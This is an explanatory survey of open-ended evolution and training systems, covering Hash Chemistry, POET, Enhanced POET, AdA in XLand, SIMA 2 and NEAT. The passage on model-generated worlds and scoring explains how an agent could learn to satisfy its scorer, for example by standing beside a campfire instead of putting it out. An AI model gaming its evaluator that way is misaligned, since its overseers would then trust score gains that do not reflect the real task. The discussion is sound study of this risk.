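In 2019 Arend Hintze presented a system that he said met every requirement proposed for open-ended evolution, including those listed by Tim Taylor. The system is very simple. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a path written in its genome as a sequence of left, right and forward instructions. It earns points for each square it crosses, with fewer points for squares that more agents have crossed.

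If agents share the points equally, four agents that cross the same square get a quarter of a point each, while an agent that finds an empty square gets a whole point. Agents that leave the crowded squares therefore do better until others follow them, so the best path keeps changing as the population changes.

Hintze measured complexity by the size of the genomes when compressed with Zlib, a standard program for shrinking files. The compressed size grew exponentially, and so did the differences between separate runs. He conceded that the agents' behaviour was still unimpressive. He concluded that researchers needed better definitions of complexity and diversity, and should stop pursuing open-endedness for its own sake.

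His choice of measurement helps explain the mismatch. Zlib compresses data by finding repetition, so a long random string remains large after compression. A genome that describes a longer and more irregular path can therefore score higher, even if the agent has gained no new ability.

In *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, Taylor rejected Hintze's conclusion and disputed his reading of the requirements. He argued that reaching a certain level of complexity is a different goal from continuing to innovate. Tierra produced complex and varied programs early on, and researchers took up open-endedness because those programs failed to keep innovating.

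Taylor also explained that Hintze's system lacks "door-opening" innovations, which give access to a new space of possibilities, as opposed to further exploration of an existing one. A gene for turning left can never mean anything else, and the system has no physical laws that could give a combination of movements a new effect. The other agents change how much a path is worth, but the scoring rule stays fixed. The agents can therefore explore paths for a very long time without ever doing anything except follow them.

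### Hash Chemistry

The complexity researcher Hiroki Sayama took a different approach to the same problem in *Cardinality Leap for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018). A system with a fixed list of types will eventually try them all, so he proposed letting individuals form groups and letting selection act on groups of any size. With 1,000 types, there are 500,500 possible pairs and more than 167 million possible groups of three. He calls this expansion a cardinality leap.

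Selection then needs a way to score groups that nobody has foreseen. Sayama used a hash function, a standard routine that turns any data into a number. The number looks random but is always the same for the same data, so a group that scores well once will score well again.

His model, Hash Chemistry, begins with ten particles on a square. At each step, the particles move a little, and the program picks random groups of neighbours and calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each group. The program is likely to copy a whole group if its score is high and delete it if its score is low. Crowding reduces the chance of copying. Each particle also has a 1% chance per step of changing to a random type.

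In 50 runs of 2,000 steps, evolution soon ran out of new types of single particle, since there were only 1,000, but the number of different groups that had copied themselves kept rising at an almost constant rate. A researcher would therefore report either an early plateau or continuing novelty in the same runs, depending on whether they took particles or groups as the components.

Sayama also ran controls in which every score was a fresh random number. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the population died out in all 100 runs. When he raised the average score to keep the particles alive, the control produced about three times as many new kinds of group as the real model. Sayama took the lower number in the real model as a sign of selection, which keeps bringing back the groups that score well. A large count of new kinds of group is therefore not evidence of adaptation.

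The size of the groups is better evidence. In the real model, the average number of particles copied together kept growing, while in the control it settled at a fixed value. Whether this growth had no limit is less certain. Sayama fitted two curves to the average, one that levels off and one that does not, and both matched the data almost perfectly (R² of 0.99974 and 0.99975). The unbounded curve did better on other statistical criteria. For the largest groups, the bounded curve did better on those criteria, probably because he had capped how many particles could crowd together. The cap also made the number of possible groups finite after all.

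Later versions simplified the model. *Non-Spatial Hash Chemistry as a Minimalistic Open-Ended Evolutionary System* (2024) describes one that removes space and has groups compete in random pairs. Groups grew much more than in the original. But in *Hash Chemistry*, a review of the family of models, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) note that this version has little diversity because selection is too strong and there are no neighbourhoods.

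A later version uses a square grid, where each individual is a connected patch of coloured cells. The program picks two occupied cells at random, compares the scores of the patches they belong to, and copies the winner over the loser, with some deaths and mutations. On grids up to 300 cells wide, typical patches stayed at two or three cells for 20,000 steps, but new patterns kept appearing.

On larger grids, patches sometimes grew uncontrollably. At a width of 320 cells, this happened in five of ten runs, and the average patch size across all ten was 1,855 cells. One giant patch could account for most of the copying, even though its score was not especially high.

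The giant patch wins because the program picks cells rather than whole patches. A patch with a share p of the occupied cells takes part in a contest with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is about 2% for a patch with 1% of the cells and 75% for one with half of them. Large patches therefore get more chances to be copied, which makes them even larger.

Small grids prevented runaway growth only because their edges cut off growing patches. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, so that the grid had no boundary, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, even on grids only 200 cells wide. The giant patches filled about 65% of the grid whatever its size. A researcher who measured complexity by the size of the largest individual would have recorded an enormous increase, when one patch had merely spread over most of the grid.

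In separate experiments, Horiguchi and Sayama changed the contest rules. If a patch always competes on its own score, one type tends to take over. If the outcome always depends on the pair, as in rock-paper-scissors, no type dominates, but the patches stay small. A mixture of the two, with contests limited to nearby patches, gave larger patches and more variety.

### Is open-endedness cheap?

These simple systems could mean that the measures are wrong, or that open-endedness is easy to achieve and researchers really want something else.

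Part of the difficulty comes from poor proxies for complexity and adaptation. The compressed size of a genome, the area of a patch and a running total of new types can all grow without any useful innovation. Hash Chemistry is not evidence against Bedau and Packard's method here, because Sayama's total included any group that had copied itself once, however soon it vanished. Their method would also have required a group to last longer than chance could explain. Sayama's second control shows why this comparison with chance is necessary.

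Better controls remove only part of the difficulty. The growth in group size depended on selection, so Hash Chemistry does adapt, and it may keep adapting for as long as it has room. But a group that scores 0.95 has no abilities that a group scoring 0.90 lacks. Open-endedness in this limited sense seems easy to achieve, since a designer can get it by combining a vast number of possibilities with a rule that consistently prefers some of them.

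In Hash Chemistry, one invention rarely makes another useful. Adding a particle to a successful group gives the new group an unrelated score, so what worked before is a poor guide to what will work next. Sayama's partial answer is that success at one size does depend on success at others, because the program may pick any part of a group for scoring, and a group lasts only if its smaller combinations also do well. But neither the groups nor their parts acquire a function the way a wing or a copying routine does.

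Taylor's door-opening innovations are closer to what the simple systems lack. Biological evolution clearly produces them, but no one has a good way to count them. Taylor and colleagues draw a similar line between quantitative novelty, which falls within a known class of possibilities, and qualitative novelty, which falls outside it, but they acknowledge that researchers still need clearer criteria for telling the two apart.

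According to Channon and colleagues, Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham propose starting with general measures and then designing specific ones for whatever the system has produced. They did this with Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which molecules evolve ways of resisting parasites. This should make it easier to recognise what an innovation does. But someone has to find the innovation before choosing how to measure it, so the specific measures cannot serve as a fixed test for comparing systems.

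### Evolution in a large grid world

A group at Harvard University's Kempner Institute has instead looked for recognisable behaviours and the conditions they need. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article from the institute, shows one of the group's worlds, a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells with 10,000 agents. The full study is *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025). Its experiments on grids of this size began with 32,768 agents, and some populations grew to more than 60,000.

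Each agent has a small neural network without memory that determines whether it moves, eats, attacks, reproduces or rests. The agents receive no reward and do not learn during their lives. An agent that has gathered enough resources can copy itself, with small random changes to the copy's network. Agents need water, energy and a material called biomass to survive and reproduce. The total amount of biomass never changes, and when an agent dies, its biomass stays where it died.

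One experiment used a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. Agents in the water ate the biomass there and multiplied. Some wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died, so biomass built up on land and ran short in the water. The population could escape this shortage if its members learned, over generations, to walk inland, eat and return.

Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour "mining". They recorded it whenever the biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They compared agents that had a compass with agents that could sense only their own condition and the resources in their cell. They ran each setting four times, for up to two million steps per run.

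| Width of the grid in cells | Compass: runs with mining | Compass: runs ending in extinction | No compass: runs with mining | No compass: runs ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Because four runs per setting are few, another 192 were added on grids 128 and 512 cells wide. Populations on the smaller grid died out at about 25 times the rate of those on the larger one. Mining appeared on the larger grid at about six times the rate on the smaller one, and having a compass increased the rate at which mining appeared about 35-fold.

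A large world offers more chances for a lucky mutation, as many small worlds running at once would, but its advantage came partly from having the space connected. The researchers tested this by giving agents with compasses the same total area in three forms: four grids 512 cells wide, 16 grids 256 cells wide, and 64 grids 128 cells wide. Mining appeared in all four of the largest worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the smallest, where many populations died out.

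Bejjani and colleagues suggest that more mutations occur in a large population, and that a successful variant takes longer to spread across a large world, so alternatives survive for longer. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, adds in John's article that a large population is less likely to be wiped out early by something harmful, and has more time to recover. The starting number of agents made little difference. The available resources determined population size, so on a grid 256 cells wide, populations that began with 128 to 8,192 agents soon reached a similar size.

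Another experiment, in open water, tested vision. Some agents could see the seven-by-seven square of cells around them, and others were blind but had a compass. On the largest grid, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 agents, compared with 23,000 for blind ones. Sighted agents moved less, ate more and attacked less often, but each of their attacks killed about 0.73 agents on average, compared with 0.24 for blind agents. On a grid 128 cells wide, sighted populations were only about 30% larger than blind ones. Widening the field of view to nine by nine cells brought no clear further benefit, and a three-by-three view helped much less.

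These agents evolved recognisable skills without a goal, which Hash Chemistry's groups did not. But people designed the sensors, the possible actions and the layout of the land, and evolution changed only the agents' colours and the numbers inside their networks. The agents could find a use for a compass but could not have grown one, whereas Pask's threads are said to have grown an ear.

The 10% rule also tests only for a behaviour that the researchers already had in mind. In a typical run on a grid 256 cells wide, the agents had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population then stayed largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps. On the largest grid, biomass built up again at the ends of the beach, and local groups evolved mining a second time. Walsman's group is now spreading its worlds over several processors to make them larger. Walsman does not know whether a simulated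 animal as clever as an octopus would need a much larger world or only a better-designed one.

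## POET and AdA: agents trained in worlds that grow with them

POET, an algorithm from Uber AI Labs, makes new landscapes as its agents improve, whereas researchers drew the landscape for the agents on the Kempner Institute's beach. It generates obstacle courses and trains a simulated walker on each one (Wang, Lehman et al., 2019, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*). Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley were the paper's senior authors, and POET is an attempt at the part of Clune's AI-GA proposal that he thought hardest, generating environments.

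### How POET works

The walker is a flat figure with a hull and two legs. A small neural network receives 24 readings, including the distance to obstacles and the positions of the joints, and controls four motors at the hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls, which also ends the attempt. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

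Each course is a short list of numbers that set the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. POET starts with one flat course paired with one untrained walker, then repeats four operations.

1. Mutation: when a walker scores 200 or more on its course, POET may copy the course with random changes, such as slightly higher stumps.
2. Minimal criterion: POET tries a walker on each new course and rejects the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
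3. Optimisation: every walker trains on its own course. The program tests 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's network and shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well.
4. Transfer: at intervals, POET tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor beats the resident, either at once or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The main runs kept up to 20 pairs and dropped the oldest courses to make room for new ones. In Soros and Stanley's Chromaria, the minimal criterion set only a lower limit that creatures had to meet. POET applies its criterion to the courses and adds an upper limit on the walker's score, because a walker learns little from a course it can already cross easily.

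Transferring walkers between courses sometimes helps in unexpected ways. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle on its knees. POET then made a copy of the course with small stumps, where the walker inherited the same gait and kept stumbling. After several hundred rounds of training, it learned to stand up and jump, and POET copied it back to the flat course, where walkers had never needed to stand. With further training, the upright walker scored 349 there, while the kneeling one reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

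### Hard courses and direct training

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a walker could learn the hard courses without this history. They trained new walkers from scratch on courses that POET had solved, using the same training method. They made five attempts on each course, of up to 16,000 training steps each.

| Course | Best score from direct training | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 | 230 |
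| Rough ground | 39.6 | 230 |
| High stumps | 13.6 | 230 |

These walkers learned to move forward and stop in front of the first serious obstacle. A walker keeps its points if it stands still but loses 100 if it tries to jump and falls. One of them lowered a foot to the bottom of a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

In a second comparison, the researchers started a walker on flat ground and gradually increased the difficulty towards that of a target course, allowing as many training steps as POET had spent on that course and its ancestors. This method often worked for the easier targets but consistently failed on the harder ones. Courses in the hardest group had stumps at least 1.2 times as high, gaps at least twice as wide and ground at least 4.5 times as rough as the standard benchmark course for this walker.

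POET solved no course in the hardest group when the researchers switched off transfer. With transfer on, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts in each run to replace a resident walker succeeded.

The comparisons with direct training are partly biased towards POET, because the researchers picked the targets from courses it had already solved. POET's search is not aimed at any particular course, so nobody can count on it to solve one chosen in advance. The results are good evidence that some skills are easier to learn by working on other problems first, but they do not show that POET would do better than direct training on a task assigned by a person.

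### Courses drawn by a network and compared by rank

A list of stump heights and gap widths can describe only a limited range of courses. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a second small neural network that generates the ground. This network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there, and repeating this along the course produces a landscape. The first networks are simple and produce only flat or sloping ground. Mutations add units and connections, and the landscapes become more intricate. In principle, such a network can produce any landscape at any level of detail.

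The change created a difficulty for the novelty check. The original POET compared courses by their stumps, gaps and roughness, and a free-form landscape has no such list. Enhanced POET compares courses by how they rank the walkers:

- It runs every current and archived walker on the course and records the scores.
- It limits very low and very high scores to fixed bounds, since outright failure and easy success reveal little about what a walker could learn.
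- It replaces the scores with ranks and spreads the ranks evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.
- It measures the distance between the resulting lists of ranks for two courses. The novelty of a course is its average distance from the five most similar ones.

For example, suppose a strider, a crawler and a hopper finish in that order on one course and receive 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If they finish in the same order on a second course, its distance from the first is zero, even if the two look quite different. On a third course with high stumps, the hopper wins and the strider comes last, so the values are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The third course's distance from the first is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41, so it counts as new.

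The method needs no knowledge of walking, so it could in principle work for mazes or games. But its measure of novelty depends on which walkers exist, so a course with a new kind of obstacle will not count as novel until some walkers handle that obstacle better than others. The method also took about 82% more training steps to reach the same variety and difficulty on the original kind of course, although a stricter rule for transfers, tested separately, saved about 20%.

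Enhanced POET ran for 60,000 rounds with 40 pairs, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues again tried to solve some of its courses without POET, this time using two training methods and a curriculum that gradually changed the ground from flat to its final shape. These methods could solve courses from early in a run, but they did much worse than POET on courses from the middle and end.

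### ANNECS, a count of problems invented and solved

The 2020 paper also introduced a measure of progress called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard, when POET creates it, for the walkers produced so far in the run, including archived ones, and if some walker eventually solves it.

In the invented run below, a course is too hard if the best earlier walker scores under 50, and too easy if that walker scores over 300.

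| Course | Created in round | Best score of any earlier walker | Solved in round | Adds to ANNECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stumps | 200 | 140 | 600 | 1 |
| Canyon | 400 | 10 | never | 0 |
| Gentle bumps | 900 | 320, by an archived walker | 900 | 0 |
| Wide gaps | 1,200 | 90 | never | 0 |
| Stumps and gaps | 1,500 | 110 | 2,600 | 1 |

The program has made five courses, but ANNECS is only 2. The bumps do not count because a walker in the archive could already cross them easily, and the canyon does not count because it was too hard from the start. The wide gaps looked learnable, and ANNECS will rise to 3 if a walker crosses them later in the run.

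Wang and colleagues plotted the median of five runs for each version. The curve for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 rounds, when the system was running out of new combinations of stumps and gaps. The curve for Enhanced POET rose in an almost straight line, slowed slightly after 30,000 rounds, and was still rising when the experiment ended. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses, which take longer to learn, and expect the curve to flatten eventually because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground.

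Enhanced POET introduced a new way of drawing courses, a new novelty check and a new transfer rule all at once, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The researchers' explanation is still plausible, because the original POET plainly had a limited stock of obstacles. Its environment stopped the growth, whereas Enhanced POET was limited by the length of the experiment.

### Why the count can rise without general ability

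ANNECS counts the environments solved by the whole collection of agents, so it can rise without any one agent becoming more capable. The walkers in Enhanced POET tended to specialise, so one that crosses jagged rock may do badly on a course that an earlier walker crossed easily.

ANNECS can keep rising even if an agent never learns a new method. For example, a program could make each maze somewhat larger than the last, for an agent that finds its way by recording every junction it has visited. When a maze has more junctions than the agent's memory can hold, the agent gets part of the way and then fails. The program then enlarges the memory, and the agent succeeds. Each maze is new, a little too hard for all earlier agents, and eventually solved, so ANNECS rises for as long as memory can be added. Yet the agent still uses its original method and can only solve mazes. Channon's example of ever-longer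 strings of ones and zeros exposed the same weakness in evolutionary activity statistics.

*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) defines generality relative to a set of tasks. Model A is more general than model B if A reaches a required standard on more of the tasks and does at least as well as B on every other task where B meets the standard. By this definition, the agent with more memory is more general if the set contains only mazes, but the extra memory makes no difference if the set contains the tasks that people do. The second condition also means that a model cannot become more general by forgetting old skills to make room for new ones.

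A measure of general ability would therefore need tasks from outside the program that generates the training problems. It would have to test the same agent on old and new tasks, so that forgetting lowered the score, and account for added memory and computation. The outside tasks are hard to choose because a fixed set would have the blind spots of any fixed benchmark, while changing the set would make scores from different years hard to compare.

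Jiang and colleagues also list three properties of a useful training environment: the agent has not yet mastered it, can learn it efficiently, and will not learn behaviour there that conflicts with what works elsewhere. POET's upper and lower limits on the score are a rough check of the first two. The third property, consistency, matters much less for POET, where each walker has its own course, than for a single agent that has to learn everything.

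### AdA and the 25 billion tasks

DeepMind trained such an agent in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. In the version described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a task combines a game, a world and any other players. The world sets the shape of the ground and the positions of objects, and the game sets the goal. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand and trained an agent called AdA in it.

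The extension added rules that transform objects when they come close to each other. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube. The program can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination may destroy an object the agent needs.

AdA sees the world in the first person and gets several attempts at each task, with each attempt lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but AdA keeps its memory. Training adjusted AdA's neural network over a vast number of tasks, until it could use what it remembered from one attempt to do better on the next. The network does not change during testing, so any improvement between attempts comes from memory.

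In one test task, some pairs of objects disappear when they meet. Given only one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations and either found the right one or ruined its chances. With more attempts, it remembered which pair worked and collected those objects more directly. By the eighth attempt, it did almost as well as a version trained further on the test tasks.

XLand allows more than 10^40 tasks. The team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games to generate a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance. Most tasks picked at random would be too easy or too hard, so the team compared two ways of selecting them.

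The simpler method gives the agent a trial run on each new task and compares its score with that of a player that does nothing. It accepts the task only if the two scores meet conditions that indicate the agent can learn from it. The other method, prioritised level replay, keeps an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, which is the gap between the best possible result and the agent's own. The agent trains only on tasks from the archive. From time to time the program tries a random new task, which replaces the archived task with the lowest estimated regret if its own estimate is higher. As AdA masters a task, the task's estimated regret falls, and it eventually drops out of the archive.

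Both methods worked much better than random selection. Replay did best when agents had many attempts at a task. The selected tasks also became more complex during training, although neither method used complexity as a criterion.

The team tested AdA on 1,000 automatically generated tasks held out of training and on 30 hand-written ones. AdA improved with extra attempts on more than 80% of the generated tasks. On the hand-written tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did. The players reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores, so comparing learning speeds is more reliable than comparing final scores.

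The hand-written tasks only partly meet the need for tests from outside the generator, because they use the same objects and physics as the training tasks. Even so, they showed that AdA could not solve a task that humans could, which required using one object as a tool to move another. The team notes that this situation is extremely rare in XLand.

The team ran two sets of experiments to find out what was limiting the agent. In the first, they varied the size of AdA's main network from 6 million to 265 million adjustable numbers. Larger agents scored higher, particularly on the tasks where agents did worst, and they gained more from extra attempts. Each time the network's size was multiplied by a given factor, scores rose by roughly the same amount, although the largest agent was not always the best choice once the team accounted for the computation it used.

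In the second experiment, agents of the same size trained on either 200 million tasks or the full 25 billion. Training on the larger pool produced higher scores on unseen tasks, and the larger of two agent sizes benefited more. The team suggests that large agents are especially prone to adapting too closely to a small pool. Increasing only task variety or only agent size therefore brings a smaller gain than increasing both. Another experiment showed that simple environments can also hold back larger agents.

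The team fixed AdA's pool of 25 billion tasks before training began, so the program could only choose from those tasks, whereas POET made new courses during the run. Jiang and colleagues would call XLand a static simulator, because its settings, however many, offer only the kinds of experience its designers built in. Under one formal definition, discussed in a later section, AdA counts as open-ended for only about a month.

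### SIMA 2 and self-generated experience

More recent systems begin with a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, is a version of the company's Gemini model that plays video games. It takes the screen image as input and produces keyboard and mouse actions, written reasoning, and conversation. The SIMA Team (2025) trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, then by rewarding it for completing tasks. It came close to human performance in the games it had trained on.

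The team then placed it in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not in its training, and let it learn without human demonstrations. Gemini models did the work that a human trainer would otherwise do:

- A task setter looks at the current situation and proposes something that the agent can probably do, such as picking up sticks. It can see which skills have scored badly and assign more practice in them.
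- SIMA 2 attempts the task.
- A scorer watches a video of the attempt and gives it 0 to 100 points under a written set of criteria, which cover whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more is a success.
- The agent trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The team first used a fixed list of tasks, so that they could measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks. The list included gathering berries, sleeping in a shelter and opening a workshop's menu. At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed 50 points on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. But the scorer also rewards directness, so an agent trained on its scores may outscore players who achieve the same result less directly.

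The team then let Gemini choose the tasks. SIMA 2 had trouble with ASKA's crafting menu at first, but learned to use it after Gemini focused on that skill. When people then gave the improved agent step-by-step instructions, it got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, replaces the game itself. It turns a written description or a starting image into a scene that a player can explore in real time. The SIMA Team divided a set of these worlds into city scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. After training on its own scored attempts, SIMA 2 improved on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in the natural scenes, such as finding a red mushroom, although it had not trained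 in them.

This result demonstrates transfer between generated worlds, but the worlds did not grow with the agent. The team chose the scenes, and Genie 3 did not generate harder ones in response to what SIMA 2 had learned. The team suggests that the agent could keep inventing and learning new tasks endlessly. Testing that would require a long run, a count of new skills and a way to recognise a plateau.

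SIMA 2 also shows why the choice of tasks matters in judging generality. It is far more capable in its training environments than an unmodified Gemini of the same type, which succeeded on only 3.2% of the game tasks there. But its initial training lowered its scores by about 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. The team considers these losses modest. Under the definition from Jiang and colleagues, SIMA 2 is more general than the original model relative to a set of games. If the set also includes mathematics and science questions that the original answered to the required standard, SIMA 2 is not more general, because it does not match the original on those questions.

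### When models make the world and score the agent

Replacing human trainers with models removes a practical limit on scoring. POET could use a formula because distance walked is easy to measure, and XLand's program can detect whether two objects are touching. But nobody can write a formula in advance for every task a model might propose in every world it might generate. A scorer that can interpret video and language can at least try to judge these tasks. Judging may also be easier than acting, since an unmodified Gemini plays these games very badly, yet its scores were good enough to train an agent that plays them well.

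The risk is that the agent learns to satisfy the scorer instead of completing the task. If the scorer counts standing beside a campfire as putting it out, training will reward standing beside campfires, and the average score will rise just as it would if the agent were really improving. Layzell's fitness formula had a similar flaw, since it counted radios as oscillators. SIMA 2 and its scorer are both based on Gemini, so they may also make the same errors. The SIMA Team adjusted the scoring criteria to agree with human preferences on a small set of recordings. This reduces the risk for behaviour like that in the recordings, but is less reassuring about behaviour that appears only after many rounds of training.

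In ASKA, the game's own program determines whether a shelter exists, independently of Gemini's assessment of the video, so the agent's progress through the game is stronger evidence than its rising scores. The team also has automatic tests for ASKA that detect text on the screen. If their results rose along with Gemini's scores during self-improvement, that would be evidence against a shared error.

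A world generated by Genie 3 is harder to check than a conventional game, which records whether a fire is lit even when the player looks away. A neural network that produces the next view from earlier views and actions need not keep such a record, so the scorer may have only the images to judge. If a lollipop turns into something else when the agent approaches, neither the agent nor the scorer can look up what it was supposed to be. In the tests in natural scenes, the improvement carried over to new images, but the same kind of scorer judged the attempts. Human ratings of those attempts would be a useful comparison, as would a test in a conventional game or with a robot.

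Jiang and colleagues describe a further danger, which they call the bootstrap problem. A model that trains on data from its own activity can end up confirming its own habits. Their example is a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon, goes there more often, becomes better at using that site and eventually stops looking anywhere else. They define the point at which learning stops as

θ* = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)}[L(Z, θ)]

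Here θ* is the model's current settings, D(θ*) is the data that a model with those settings produces, and L is its error on an item of data Z. Under this equation, no other settings would give a lower average error on that data. Retraining therefore changes nothing, even if the model has learned nothing outside the data.

Their remedy is to search actively for data on which the model does badly. Gemini's task setter does some of this when it assigns more practice in weak skills, as it did with the crafting menu. But it identifies weak skills from the scorer's ratings, so it has no basis for assigning practice in a skill that the scorer wrongly rates as mastered.

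## Neural networks that grow their own structure

POET's walkers and AdA became more capable, but the structure of their neural networks did not change. A neural network consists of nodes joined by connections, each with a weight that sets how strongly one node affects the next. Engineers usually choose the nodes and connections in advance, and training changes only the weights.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error. It suits a fixed structure because nodes can't be added or removed by tiny amounts. A large enough fixed network can in principle approximate any continuous function, but someone has to find a sufficient size, mostly by trial and error, so searching for a better structure may still be worthwhile. Clune's AI-generating algorithms would leave the choice of structure to a program.

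When a program adds a node to a neural network, the network usually performs worse until the weights around the node have adjusted. If the program keeps only the best-performing networks, it will discard those with new nodes before the nodes become useful.

### NEAT: adding structure a little at a time

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) presents an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT. It starts with networks that have no hidden nodes (nodes between the inputs and outputs). Mutations can change a weight, connect two existing nodes, or insert a node into an existing connection. An inserted node gets an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight equal to the original connection's weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly.

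NEAT also combines pairs of networks, which is difficult when their structures differ. Suppose one parent lists three hidden nodes as A, B, C, and the other lists equivalent nodes as C, B, A. An offspring that takes its first node from the second parent and the rest from the first has C, B, C and lacks A. To avoid this, NEAT numbers each new connection when it first appears. Offspring inherit the numbers, so NEAT can match connections that have the same origin.

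The numbers also show how closely two networks are related. NEAT calculates a distance

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

Here E is the number of connections in one network that are newer than any in the other, and D is the number of other connections that only one network has. W is the average difference between the weights of the connections they share, N adjusts for size and is 1 for small networks, and the c values are constants. In most of the experiments c₁ and c₂ were 1 and c₃ was 0.4. If E is 2, D is 1 and W is 0.5, the distance is 3.2, which is above the usual threshold of 3, so the networks belong to different species.

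NEAT divides each network's score by the number of networks in its species, then assigns offspring according to each species' total. If an established species has 30 networks that score 90 each and a new species has two that score 40 each, the totals after division are 90 and 40. The new species therefore gets about 31% of the offspring, although it makes up only 6% of the population. This gives a new structure time to improve, but a species that has not improved for 15 generations can no longer reproduce.

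Stanley and Miikkulainen first tried NEAT on exclusive or, a small logic problem in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network needs at least one hidden node to solve it. NEAT solved it in all 100 runs, with an average of 2.35 hidden nodes. It found the smallest possible network in only 22 runs, so it often added more structure than the problem required.

A harder test was to balance two poles on a moving cart. In one run, a mutation in generation 21 connected the sensor for the long pole's angle to a hidden node that had received only the cart's position. The network could now combine the two readings, and its score rose sharply. Stanley and Miikkulainen then removed parts of NEAT to see which mattered.

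| Version of NEAT | Networks tested per solution, on average | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,600 | 0% |
| Without combining parents | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random structures at the start | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random structures at the start, no species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Fixed structure with 10 hidden nodes | 30,239 | 80% |

The averages leave out failed runs. The comparison in the last row, which seems to show that growth is essential, is not quite fair. NEAT's own solutions had between zero and four hidden nodes, so the fixed networks were larger and had more weights to tune. A control with four fixed hidden nodes would have separated the benefit of growing from the benefit of being small. Another evolutionary method, ESP, also used 10 fixed hidden nodes and needed only 3,800 tests, which was not a statistically significant difference from NEAT.

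NEAT had a clearer advantage when the network received no information about speed and had to work it out. It needed about 33,000 tests, compared with 169,000 for ESP. ESP got stuck and restarted about four times per solution, but the two methods were about equally fast apart from these restarts. NEAT searched many structures at once, so it was less likely to get stuck in all of them.

### The same rule in every node

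NEAT's description of a network lists every connection separately, so it grows with the network. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections but only about 30,000 active genes, according to *Towards Self-Assembling Artificial Neural Networks through Neural Developmental Programs* (Najarro, Sudhakaran and Risi, 2023). Genes therefore cannot list each connection and must instead encode rules for growing them.

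A neural developmental program is an artificial rule of this kind. It consists of up to three small neural networks, and every node in the growing network uses identical copies of them. Each node also has a state, a short list of numbers that can differ from node to node. In the version trained by evolution, a growth step works as follows:

1. Nodes pass their states to their neighbours, and the first small network updates each node's state.
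2. The second network reads each node's new state and determines whether the node divides. A new node connects to its parent and to its parent's neighbours.
3. The third network reads the states of two nodes and sets the weight between them.

After a set number of steps, the grown network is scored on a task. An evolutionary algorithm uses the score to adjust the rule, then grows new networks from the adjusted versions.

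In an invented example, a network starts as a single node, A, and a node divides if it has fewer than three neighbours. All nodes that qualify divide at the same time.

| Growth step | Nodes that divide | New nodes and their neighbours | Total nodes | Total connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B (A) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | A and B | C (A, B) and D (A, B) | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | C and D | E (A, B, C) and F (A, B, D) | 6 | 11 |

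In the third step, A and B do not divide because they already have three neighbours each. After that step, every node has at least three neighbours, so growth stops at six nodes, although the rule does not include that number. If the threshold had been two neighbours instead of three, growth would have stopped at four nodes.

A real rule has more parameters (adjustable numbers), but still far fewer than the number of connections in a large network. Suppose that each state has eight numbers and each of the three small networks has eight hidden nodes. The first network has 144 parameters, the second 81 and the third 145, or 370 in all. If every node divides at every step, a single node becomes 128 nodes after seven steps. The same 370 parameters can set a weight for each of the 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 pairs of nodes, or for each of the 32,640 pairs that exist after one more step.

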